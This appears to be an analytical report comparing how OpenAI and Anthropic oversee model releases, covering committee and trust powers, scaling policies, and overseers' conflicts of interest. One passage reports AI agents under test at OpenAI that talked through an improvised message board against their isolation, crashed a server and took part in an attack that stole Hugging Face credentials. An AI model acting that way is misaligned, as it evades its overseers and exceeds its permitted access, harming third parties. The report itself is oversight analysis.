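OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, sets out its procedure. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates then makes the final decision, so he can approve a model that worries the group.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the Foundation's board can overrule him. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a contract the state made with the nonprofit before letting the restructuring proceed, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This is a strong power because OpenAI writes those thresholds, and a committee that could only check whether the company had followed its policy could not act if the policy was too weak.

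The committee's authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The same board could presumably change it, but must first tell the Attorney General about any material change. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), two new directors joined both of OpenAI's boards in July 2026. With Paul Christiano's arrival in September, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business, which gives them a reason to be impatient with a strict committee. The memorandum requires only Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, and one other director to stay off the business's board.

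Kolter may attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's board and its committees, and he receives all the safety information that board receives. This gives him much better information than OpenAI's outside directors had in 2023. But if managers never tell the board about a worrying test, he won't learn of it from the board's papers. The committee can ask for more information, but it wouldn't know to ask about the test unless it already suspected a problem.

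Staff who could investigate independently would help the committee. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the business, although it has hired people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Under the memorandum, however, OpenAI Group must supply the staff and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what that includes if the two disagree. The Foundation's directors could therefore get the committee more staff if it has too few.

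### The same model at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, in effect in its current version since July 2026. Specialists at the company draft a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. After approving the report, they promptly send it and their decision to the board and the Trust.

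So Anthropic's overseers normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with every model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks.

Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly on training, tests and safeguards. Since April 2026 the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. None of the trustees is a specialist in AI safety, so the power to bring one in is probably more useful to them than another briefing.

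The reviewers who comment on the risk, their organisation and the people they report to must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The policy sets no such condition for the two people who make the decision and so accept the risk on everyone's behalf. One of them, Dario Amodei, held shares worth about $20 billion when the company went public. The reviewers' comments may come too late to affect a release, because they can receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and then have 30 days to respond. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

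The board can overrule Amodei, as the board of any Delaware company can overrule its chief executive. It is less clear whether a dangerous release needs the board's approval. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen "any explicit mandate" in the prospectus for leaving such decisions to the board. The board's safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, is the obvious place for an objection to start, but the scaling policy assigns duties to the board as a whole and does not mention the committee. Unless the board has delegated more power to them, the two men would need at least two other directors to join them to stop a release.

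If the board does nothing, the trustees can replace the directors they elected, but this is slow. Anthropic's board had an empty seat for more than four months after Jay Kreps resigned, and by then the model in the example would have been on sale for a long time. The prospect of removal might work faster, since directors who know the trustees are alarmed may act before they lose their seats.

### When the Trust has to approve

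Bilanz's report that the Trust can block important decisions is partly right, because the scaling policy makes one exception to the normal procedure. Anthropic may argue for going ahead with a dangerous model because other companies' models already create much of the danger, which the policy calls a marginal risk analysis. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report.

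Suppose Anthropic accepts that its model carries a 1% risk, but expects a competitor to release an equally dangerous one next week. It might conclude that its own release adds only 0.1% to the existing risk. The trustees could then refuse to approve the report without first replacing any directors. But if the executives conclude that the model's own risk is just 0.2%, they can approve the report themselves and tell the trustees afterwards.

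The trustees' veto therefore depends on which argument the executives use. An executive who wants to avoid a vote has a reason to find that the risk is low in absolute terms, which is also the conclusion a shareholder would find most comfortable. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgment calls in interpreting the policy, presumably including whether an argument played a "major" role. An outside reviewer could challenge a doubtful call, as could some of the 200 or more employees who must receive the unredacted report.

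Whether a model has crossed a risk threshold can be a close judgment, and at Anthropic the executives make it first. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's August report with access to private data. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Days later, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic decided that it had met its threshold for such acceleration, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. Neither finding shows that Anthropic made a dangerous mistake in August, but they do show that careful people can disagree about which side of a threshold a model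 is on.

The veto also comes from a policy the company can change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The trustees could replace directors who voted to abolish the veto, but they could not stop the vote. OpenAI cannot remove the SSC's power as easily, because ending the memorandum requires the Attorney General's written consent.

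| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who assesses the model | Safety Advisory Group | Internal specialists |
| Who normally decides | The chief executive or his designate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule them | The SSC | The board, and in one case the Trust |
| What overseers receive | The SSC's chair sees the board's safety papers | The board and the Trust get the Risk Report and the decision |
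| Who can replace those who overrule | The Foundation's board | The Trust, for four of the seven directors |

### What the mission-only rule forbids

The memorandum also says that OpenAI Group's charter must require its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same limit applies to the members of the SSC. A director therefore may not use the $30 billion that investors would lose without a release as a reason to vote for it.

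Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' money against other interests on every question, including safety. If they give a dollar of shareholders' money the same weight as a dollar of harm to strangers, they will approve the model in the example when the risk is below 0.27%. But Delaware law does not specify the weights, and a director who gave shareholders' money ten times as much weight would accept a risk of up to 1.5%. The safe harbour that Vice Chancellor Cook applied in July would probably protect that director from a lawsuit.

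On paper, OpenAI's rule is stricter, because its safety committee must ignore the billions that the OpenAI Foundation gains from a release. Anthropic's trustees gain nothing from a release, but the directors they elect may count the shareholders' profit in its favour.

The rule still allows arguments that lead to the same result as a concern for profit. Suppose that delaying the model would deprive users of $10 billion in benefits, and that an accident would cause $10,000 billion in external harm. A director who counts only these two amounts would accept a risk of up to 0.1%. Another director also believes that falling behind would let a reckless competitor lead the industry, which would cost humanity $200 billion. That director would accept a risk of up to 2.1% without mentioning shareholders.

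The second director might be right. Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its scaling policy, which warns that if careful companies stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". But nobody can measure the $200 billion, and a director who favors the release can easily choose a high estimate. Grants raise the same difficulty. The Foundation is a stockholder, so the rule excludes its financial interests, yet its grants are supposed to advance the mission. The memorandum does not specify whether directors must ignore a larger endowment as a stockholder's gain or may consider it as a benefit to humanity.

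The validity of OpenAI's rule is also legally unsettled, because on certain issues the rule drops one of the three interests that Delaware law requires directors to balance. The memorandum relies on a section of Delaware law that lets a company's charter change how its board governs. Cook's decision did not address this kind of clause. A shareholder who lost a great deal of money from a delay might well challenge the clause in court.

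### Which decisions are about safety

The rule applies only to "safety and security issues", and Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase. The phrase obviously covers halting a model that could help someone make a weapon, but it is harder to say whether it covers the number of people who test models, the date of a product launch or a contract with the Pentagon.

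Not For Private Gain mentions reports that OpenAI's model Astra uses a technique that makes it cheaper to run but harder to monitor. A director could ignore the savings if they saw the choice of technique as a safety issue, but would count them if they saw it as an engineering question with some effect on safety. Somebody has to classify the decision before the rule can apply, and if the directors do it themselves, those who want to consider money have a reason to define safety issues narrowly.

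Most safety decisions also never reach a director. The rule names OpenAI Group's board and the members of the SSC, but not the company's employees. The rule leaves unclear whether Altman, a director, must follow it when he decides on a release as chief executive.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI employees made several safety decisions that had serious consequences. From May, AI agents that the company was training and testing communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. On 27 June, staff connected suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. Around 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stole some of its internal credentials. OpenAI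 took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had not released these models, so the power to halt releases alone would not have prevented the attack. The SSC can also review how OpenAI develops its models, which would have covered the tests. To use that power in time, the committee would have needed to know about the message board, or at least about the activity that staff noticed in June. OpenAI has not disclosed when the committee found out.

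### What the September review found

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review assesses OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments the company made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The review rates OpenAI as compliant with five, "presumed compliant" with eight and "potentially noncompliant" with three, including the mission-only rule and the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources. The other four are partly met, uncertain or still to be decided.

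The campaign's case on the mission-only rule rests mainly on the Hugging Face attack. It argues that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable, and that this casts doubt on whether OpenAI put its mission first. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect. Carelessness, confusion and overwork could have produced the same mistakes at a company with no shareholders. The review does not identify a director who weighed profit in a safety decision, though outsiders could hardly expect to find one. Members of advocacy groups wrote the review, and they consider the restructuring "a major loss for the public", but they credit OpenAI where they think it deserves it. They also acknowledge that models from Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' systems, in incidents they consider less serious.

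The criticism of the Preparedness Framework is better supported, because anyone can read the document. OpenAI had promised to consider updating it at least once a year, but after 17 months the framework still did not mention the SSC's power to stop a release. It also contained no safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities, the most dangerous level, because OpenAI planned to write them before any model reached that level. By September OpenAI had classified Astra as critical for its hacking ability, and the framework still lacked those safeguards.

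OpenAI has called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and assigned the SSC to oversee the investigation. It announced new safeguards and an update to the framework in August, before the review came out. Christiano's appointment to only the Foundation's board dealt with another of the review's complaints.

### Who could enforce the rule

California's Attorney General could sue OpenAI's nonprofit Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court for breaking the memorandum. The Foundation could dismiss directors of the business who ignored the rule, but most of them also sit on its own board. Other shareholders might claim that the directors had violated the charter, but they would usually have little financial reason to, because the violation would have made these shareholders richer. Members of the public, whom the rule protects, are not parties to the memorandum.

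The Attorney General's office is therefore the most plausible enforcer. OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available to meet with the office every quarter, and a committee of the Foundation's board must be available twice a year. For certain large transactions, such as a change of control, the office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum provides no similar budget for examining a model, so the office would have to judge technical safety decisions with its own staff.

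The hardest part of enforcing the present rule would be proving that directors had broken it, because it restricts which reasons they may consider. OpenAI's 2019 rules instead barred directors with a stake from voting on certain decisions, and anyone with the minutes could check who had voted. Under the present rule, if the minutes record that the directors discussed humanity's interest in rapid progress, an investigator would struggle to prove that they were really thinking about the share price.

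Another law helps somewhat by letting California fine an AI developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own published safety framework. In the example, a delay costs the company $30 billion, which is 30,000 times the maximum fine for one violation. The embarrassment of a public case would probably hurt a company of this size more than the fine.

Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable contract to enforce. Its scaling policy calls for a third party to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, and employees can report violations anonymously. The board receives quarterly updates on these reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewritten policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026, welcomes the extra transparency but notes that it still relies largely on the company's own reporting.

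That rewrite also removed Anthropic's promise to keep the risks of its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The company now describes what the whole industry should do and explains that it cannot promise to do all of it alone. GovAI thinks honesty about this is better than a promise the company would not keep, but worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. With a weaker promise, overseers have fewer occasions to object that executives have broken it.

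### Whether a rule can cancel an incentive

The mission-only rule requires OpenAI's directors to ignore the money the Foundation would gain from a release. Even if every director sincerely follows it, releasing the model at a 1% risk would still make the Foundation about $4 billion richer on average.

In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's valuation experiment, advisers stayed biased even when paid extra for accuracy, which gives some reason to doubt that people can follow such an instruction. The advisers were only valuing a company, and directors might try harder when lives are at stake. But a director who underestimated the risk because of the Foundation's money would think that the mission favoured release, and so would not feel that they were breaking the rule.

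The rule against weighing money is more useful against a director who knows that money is the issue. Colleagues can cut off a discussion of lost revenue by pointing out that the charter forbids it. A cautious director can vote for delay without explaining to investors why safety was worth $30 billion, and has a good defence if they sue. The rule therefore helps directors who already want to refuse a release more than it makes others want to refuse.

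Trustees without shares have no financial interest to set aside, but a trustee who wants to be strict must persuade directors who are legally free to give profit a large weight. A mission-only rule would strengthen that trustee's position, and having a disinterested Trust doesn't prevent Anthropic from adopting one.

### Known delays, and what silence shows

The SSC has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions the committee's questions had delayed a release while it waited for more data, and that nobody at the company had pushed back.

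This sworn testimony is the best public evidence that an overseer at either company can slow a release. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of resistance might mean that managers respect the committee, or that the delays were too short to cost much. The committee has also not yet shown that it can delay a release when managers resist.

The dates of the two formal requests would be especially informative. The committee received its powers in September 2024, and the Foundation received its 26% stake in October 2025. If both requests came before the Foundation had its stake, they show how the committee behaved when the nonprofit had much less to gain from an ordinary rise in OpenAI's value. If they came afterwards, they would be modest evidence that a large institutional stake does not prevent refusal.

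OpenAI also paused part of its work on Astra in August 2026, after concluding that the model might have critical hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and has since released the model. Not For Private Gain treats the pause as an example of the company following its framework, but does not make clear whether the SSC asked for it.

The best-known delay at Anthropic came from its chief executive, Amodei, who announced it in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

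Amodei held models back even though he had a personal fortune in Anthropic shares and the company had been public for less than two weeks, so a large stake did not make refusal impossible. He may have thought the risk was high enough to threaten shareholders as well, or he may have cared more about other things than about the share price. The pause is less clear as evidence about oversight, because under the scaling policy Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have ordered it without the board or the Trust.

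There is no publicly known case of the Trust or Anthropic's board stopping a release that the chief executive wanted. Outsiders can't tell whether this is because the trustees never objected to anything, or because they changed plans through private advice or chose directors cautious enough to make a confrontation unnecessary. The trustees' approval is also required only in unusual circumstances, which may not have arisen while Anthropic rated the risk from its models as low.

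Both companies could publish more in their annual reports. The Trust writes the closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, and OpenAI Group must publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission. *Not For Private Gain* has asked OpenAI to use its report to disclose when and how the SSC has required safeguards or delayed a model. If the Trust gave a similar account of the Risk Reports it had approved, refused or sent for outside review, readers could begin to compare how the two bodies use their powers.

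## Indirect financial ties of overseers who hold no shares

When Ben Bernanke joined the Trust, Anthropic wrote that its trustees "hold no equity in Anthropic, don't share in its profits" and receive pay only for their time and service. That rules out a direct stake, but not financial ties through a trustee's employer, family or next job. OpenAI's directors have ties of these kinds, several of them through their own companies.

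### Six routes

| Route | What the money depends on |
| --- | --- |
| An employer that takes donations from the company or its shareholders | The donors' goodwill |
| A fund that holds the company's shares | The share price |
| A business that buys from the company or sells to it | The contract, and how fast the company grows |
| A relative who owns shares | The share price |
| A fee for the oversight role | Reappointment |
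| A job or donation the overseer hopes for | The goodwill of whoever would offer it |

An overseer whose financial tie depends on the share price has incentives like those of a small shareholder, who in the earlier example would object to a release if the risk were above 3%. There is no such threshold when the tie depends on an executive's goodwill. If a chief executive badly wants a release, an overseer who hopes for a job from him does better by agreeing whether the risk is 1% or 10%, although a shareholder would object at 10%.

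The founders' goodwill can also be worth far more money than a rise in the company's value. Suppose a trustee runs a charity that hopes to receive $100 million in shares from Anthropic's founders. A decision that raises the company's value by 2% would make the gift worth $2 million more, but a quarrel that leads the founders to choose another charity would cost the trustee's charity all $100 million.

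### What the law counts as independent

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, uses fixed limits. A director is not independent if the company has paid them more than $120,000, not counting board fees, in any twelve months of the past three years. A director is also not independent if they are an executive of an organisation whose payments to or from the company exceed $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's annual revenue, whichever is larger. This limit covers the company's gifts to a charity that the director runs. The board must also conclude that no other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment.

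Fixed limits are easy to check, but they become very loose when the company is large. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). Five per cent of that is $815 million, so a director could run a business that paid Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars a year and still be within the limit.

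Delaware's courts consider the whole relationship between overseers and the people they oversee. In *In re Oracle* (2003), shareholders accused four directors of the software company Oracle, including its chief executive, Larry Ellison, of selling shares before bad news came out. Oracle asked two other directors, both Stanford professors, to investigate, and they recommended dropping the case. But one of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the investigators. Another accused director chaired a foundation that had given Stanford nearly $12 million, and Ellison had also given the university millions.

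Neither investigator depended on those gifts for his salary. Vice Chancellor Leo Strine still found that they had not proved their independence, because people care about more than money. "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus," he wrote. The accused directors later won the case, so the investigators may have been right, even though the court could not rely on their judgment.

The investigators would have passed Nasdaq's test despite the gifts to Stanford, because they were professors rather than executives of the university. The large gifts also came from directors' foundations, and Nasdaq counts only payments by the company. Conversely, a billionaire who earned $130,000 from the company for consulting would fail Nasdaq's test, although a Delaware judge might well decide that the sum was too small to matter to them.

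*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people and a shareholder sued the company's managers and directors. The Delaware Supreme Court had to decide whether enough of the board could fairly judge a claim against the chief executive, Paul Kruse. One director, W. J. Rankin, had risen from assistant to chief financial officer under Kruse's family. The family had also helped raise $450,000 for a college building named after Rankin.

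A lower court had thought Rankin independent, partly because he had once voted against Kruse on a governance question. Strine, by then chief justice, disagreed, reasoning that such a vote is easier than deciding to sue someone. The same caution applies to an AI company's overseers, who may argue with managers over small things for years before anyone learns whether they would stop a release worth billions.

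In March 2025 Delaware made such challenges harder. If a listed company's board decides that a director meets the exchange's independence test, the law now presumes that the director is disinterested in a transaction to which they are not a party. A shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. Nasdaq's fixed limits can therefore now affect cases in Delaware's courts too. Anthropic's directors became eligible for this presumption when the company listed in November 2026, while OpenAI Group's would become eligible only once it listed.

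Nasdaq's test does not apply to Anthropic's trustees because they are not directors. If a trustee ran a charity that received half its income from Anthropic, that would not break the exchange's rules.

### The trustees' employers

All four current trustees work for institutions that raise money from donors. Neil Buddy Shah is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine is chief executive of the Center for a New American Security. Raising money is part of both jobs. Ben Bernanke is a fellow at the Brookings Institution and Christopher Stubbs is a professor at Harvard, so one lost donation would hardly affect either of them.

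Some of the money already comes from Anthropic's shareholders. Brookings has disclosed in its articles on AI that Google and Microsoft give it unrestricted support, and Fontaine's organisation has listed both companies among its supporters. This is weak evidence of a conflict of interest. The two companies fund a lot of policy research in Washington, and because both also compete with Anthropic, it is not obvious whether their money would bias a trustee for or against it.

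Zach Robinson had a closer tie until he left the Trust in January 2026. He ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, so Robinson's employer depended heavily on one of the company's shareholders. But Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook and would still have had plenty to give away if Anthropic had failed. Open Philanthropy also spent large sums on reducing the risks of AI, so a trustee who wanted to please it might have been stricter with Anthropic.

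Jason Matheny left the Trust in December 2023. Anthropic said he wanted to pre-empt conflicts of interest with the policy work of his employer, the RAND Corporation. This was a demanding standard, since he did not wait for an actual conflict. If the other trustees had applied it to donations, some of them might have had to leave as well.

### Where the pledged shares may go

The founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares could make these ties much larger. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the pledge at $112 billion at the offer price. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion more, by a TechCrunch estimate she cites, and Anthropic's matching gifts would add roughly $53 billion. The three sums together equal nearly a third of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025.

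According to the prospectus, the founders' pledges to donate money are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the timing, amounts and recipients are undecided. The founders could give to charities directly, to private foundations or to donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor gives up the money at once but can recommend for years afterwards where it should go, and no law sets a deadline for spending it. Most of the founders' shares are locked up for up to a year after the flotation.

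The delay matters because a charity still hoping for a gift has more to fear from the donor than one that has already received it. Shah's organisation works on health in poor countries and Fontaine's on national security, including AI. Both could plausibly receive gifts from people who made their money from AI and worry about its effects. A gift to either of 0.1% of the founders' pledge would be $112 million. No public record shows that a trustee has asked for such a gift or that a founder has offered one, though a trustee could see the possibility without an offer.

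Some of the employees' money could reach a trustee's charity without anyone at Anthropic choosing that charity. GiveWell, a charity evaluator where Shah used to work, has made grants to both the Clinton Health Access Initiative and Evidence Action, which the former trustee Kanika Bahl runs. When employees give through GiveWell, its researchers choose the recipients. Those researchers have no reason to punish a strict trustee, so this tie is much weaker than a gift from a founder.

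The matching gifts enlarge employees' own charitable stake. Canelakes reports that Anthropic adds three shares for each share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for each share that newer staff pledge. A longer-serving employee who pledged $1 million in shares would therefore direct $4 million to charity, and a 2% rise in the share price would add $80,000. That gain could matter to employees if they have to vote on the Trust's fourth seat.

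The founders would lose very little power by giving their shares away. Sataua explains that each keeps a say over the controlling Class F share as long as they hold at least 2% of the ordinary shares they had at the flotation, so a founder could give away 98% and still vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the exhibits to the prospectus. They let Dario Amodei vote shares that belong to charities, which gain when the share price rises. If a trustee's employer accepted donated shares and kept them, it would have an institutional stake in the company that the trustee oversees.

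Anthropic could also donate to a trustee's employer. It has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers, a subject Brookings also researches. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it announced a wholly owned fund with 5% of the company's shares. A grant from either source would be easier to trace than a founder's private gift.

### Overseers who became executives

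When Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the Trust in January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that he would leave the Carnegie Endowment in July to lead two programmes at Stanford. On 4 August he became an Anthropic executive instead. He reports to Daniela Amodei (Dastin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*), who had welcomed him to the Trust seven months earlier.

The Trust gained its majority on the board during those months. If Cuéllar was already discussing a job by then, he was helping to choose the board that would supervise his future employer. This conflict of interest hardly arose if the talks began in July. He stepped down when he took the job, so he never held both positions openly.

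Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined OpenAI's board in March 2024. In May 2025 OpenAI named her chief executive of applications, in charge of the products that earn most of its money. Before OpenAI offered her the job, she already had a business tie to it through Instacart, which had worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT and on an early AI agent.

A future job at an AI company is among the largest of these ties, because the whole benefit goes to one person and senior staff usually receive shares. It may also tempt good overseers more than poor ones, since companies want to hire people with judgment and experience. The fee paid to Anthropic's trustees is a smaller worry. Fellow trustees decide whether a trustee serves another year, so Anthropic's managers cannot end the fee because they dislike a vote.

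### What Anthropic's directors may own

Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested but does not say the same of the directors they elect. A trustee with no shares may therefore choose a director who has many. Rijo lists an agreement on directors' pay among the exhibits. Large American companies typically pay outside directors a little over $300,000 a year, more than half of it in stock.

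If Anthropic follows that custom, new directors will have fairly modest stakes. A director who built up $800,000 in shares over four years would gain $16,000 on average from the release with a 1% risk. Grants from before the flotation could be worth much more. When Reed Hastings joined the board in May 2025, investors had recently valued the company at $61.5 billion, and at the flotation it was valued at about $1.5 trillion. Part of that increase came from issuing new shares, but a grant worth $200,000 then could easily be worth a few million dollars today. Nasdaq would still treat a director who held such a grant as independent.

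Before Anthropic's IPO, one director, Yasmin Razavi, had a documented tie to the company through a fund, and nobody presented her as disinterested. The preferred shareholders elected her, and she is a partner at Spark Capital, a venture firm that led an investment in Anthropic in 2023. Partners in such firms normally keep part of the profit on investments, so a partner can have a strong interest in the share price without owning shares in her own name.

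The evidence about Jay Kreps is much weaker. loops presumed that he left the board in May 2026 because of a conflict of interest, but gave no source. Kreps was chief executive of the data company Confluent when he joined the board, but neither that job nor his departure is enough to establish a conflict.

### OpenAI's directors and their businesses

Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. This was accurate for shares he held directly, but it left out an indirect interest mentioned in OpenAI's description of its structure. He held that interest through a fund of the start-up investor Y Combinator, which had made a small investment in OpenAI before he worked there full-time. The amount was probably trivial compared with his other wealth.

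Altman also legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, until another manager took control in 2024. Helen Toner complained that year that he had not told the board about it while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI replied that the arrangement had been temporary and that Altman had no personal financial interest in the fund. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, Altman should have told the directors, since they could not judge whether his ownership was a conflict without knowing about it.

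Altman's investments in companies that deal with OpenAI are much larger. He controlled about 9% of Reddit when it was preparing to go public in early 2024. That May, OpenAI agreed to use Reddit's content, and Reddit's shares rose about 10%, adding tens of millions of dollars to the value of his stake. OpenAI disclosed the conflict when it announced the deal, and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

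Altman had also put $375 million into Helion, a company trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2024 that OpenAI was discussing buying power from it and that Altman had recused himself from the talks. He is a personal investor in the chipmaker Cerebras, and OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion worth of computing capacity from it.

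Recusal works reasonably well for a single contract, because someone else can compare Helion's price with other suppliers' prices. But Altman cannot recuse himself from deciding how fast OpenAI grows, because that is his job, and OpenAI will need more chips and electricity if it trains larger models and releases them sooner. His 2023 nonprofit salary of $76,001 is therefore a poor guide to what he has at stake.

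Other directors have ties to OpenAI's customers. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service AI agents built partly on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose service Poe sells access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. A better OpenAI model would improve what both companies sell, so a long delay in releasing it could cost both men money. But either company could use another developer's models in the meantime, so the loss would be much smaller than OpenAI's.

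Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, has a financial tie that is unusual because it might favour caution. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses. OpenAI reported results from Gray Swan's testing platform when it released its o1 model in December 2024. Stricter testing requirements could bring Gray Swan more work, but the company also has reason to stay on good terms with developers, especially one as important as OpenAI.

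An overseer can also have a financial tie through marriage. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. His wife, Daniela Amodei, worked at OpenAI before she co-founded Anthropic, and he has disclosed that she held equity in both companies. A spouse's shares are very close to a personal stake, but a rule limited to the overseer's own holdings would not cover them.

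Unlike a listed company, OpenAI Group does not have to publish what it pays its directors. The Foundation's annual tax return must show the taxable pay its directors receive from the Foundation and related organisations, but a grant of shares may not appear there until it becomes taxable. If OpenAI Group went public, it would have to disclose more.

### Ties too remote to matter

An indirect tie matters more if the money is large compared with the overseer's income or their organisation's budget, and if a safety decision could change it. A long list of connections can make anyone look compromised. When Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board, the company noted that he had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, which now owns Anthropic shares. He left Microsoft in 2009, so that job gives him little reason to approve a release today.

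In 2025, OpenAI committed $50 million to a research programme with 15 institutions, including Harvard. An equal share would be about $3 million, less than a thousandth of Harvard's annual budget. That is unlikely to influence how Stubbs supervises one of OpenAI's competitors.

Now that Anthropic is listed, trustees may also come to own a little of it through pension funds that track the whole market. If Anthropic made up 2% of such a fund, a trustee with $1 million in the fund would have $20,000 invested in Anthropic, and would gain $400 on average from the release with a 1% risk. A trustee whose charity is waiting to hear from the founders about funding has a far stronger reason to avoid an argument with them.

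## How overseers with no financial stake can still be captured

A trustee might approve nearly everything Anthropic proposes even if they own no shares, want no job there and run no charity seeking the founders' money. The company may usually be right, or it may have captured the trustee, who has come to share its views because of how they were chosen, whom they listen to and whom they like. Outsiders will struggle to tell which, and the trustee may not know either.

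Most research on this subject is about ordinary company boards, where researchers can check whether directors dismissed a failing chief executive or approved a bad purchase. It measures how well directors protect shareholders, not the public, but reluctance to challenge the person in charge would weaken safety oversight too.

### Selection by the people under supervision

*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) counts a director as "co-opted" if they joined after the chief executive took office, because chief executives usually influence who joins. In its sample of American companies from 1996 to 2010, on average, 47% of a board's directors were co-opted.

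Boards are normally more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company does badly. This link was about two-thirds weaker when co-option was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the gap between an average board and one in the top sixth. Chief executives with co-opted boards also earned more, although their pay did not depend more on results.

The share of directors who met the usual tests of independence explained very little of this. Independent directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office were weak monitors, less strict than those who had joined earlier.

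Successful chief executives stay longer, so more directors arrive during their tenure, and boards may have good reason to be patient with them. But Coles and colleagues found similar results after removing the effect of the chief executive's time in office. They also used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that forced some companies to appoint more independent directors. These new directors had all arrived after the chief executive, so the change also made boards more co-opted. The results still mostly held. However, the study counted every chief executive who left before the age of 60 as dismissed, and some must have left by choice.

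Gratitude may explain part of the effect. *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings* (2023) points to the norm of reciprocity, by which people feel they owe something to whoever gave them a valuable position.

By the same measure, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors, or 82%, are co-opted. Besides Altman, only Adam D'Angelo joined before Altman became chief executive in 2019. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had also joined before he became chief executive. That fits the research, although four directors are too few to prove much and Altman was already on the board when they joined.

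The measure is less useful for Anthropic because Dario Amodei has run the company since it began, so every outside director and trustee arrived after him, whoever chose them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. The trustees choose later trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", in the company's words.

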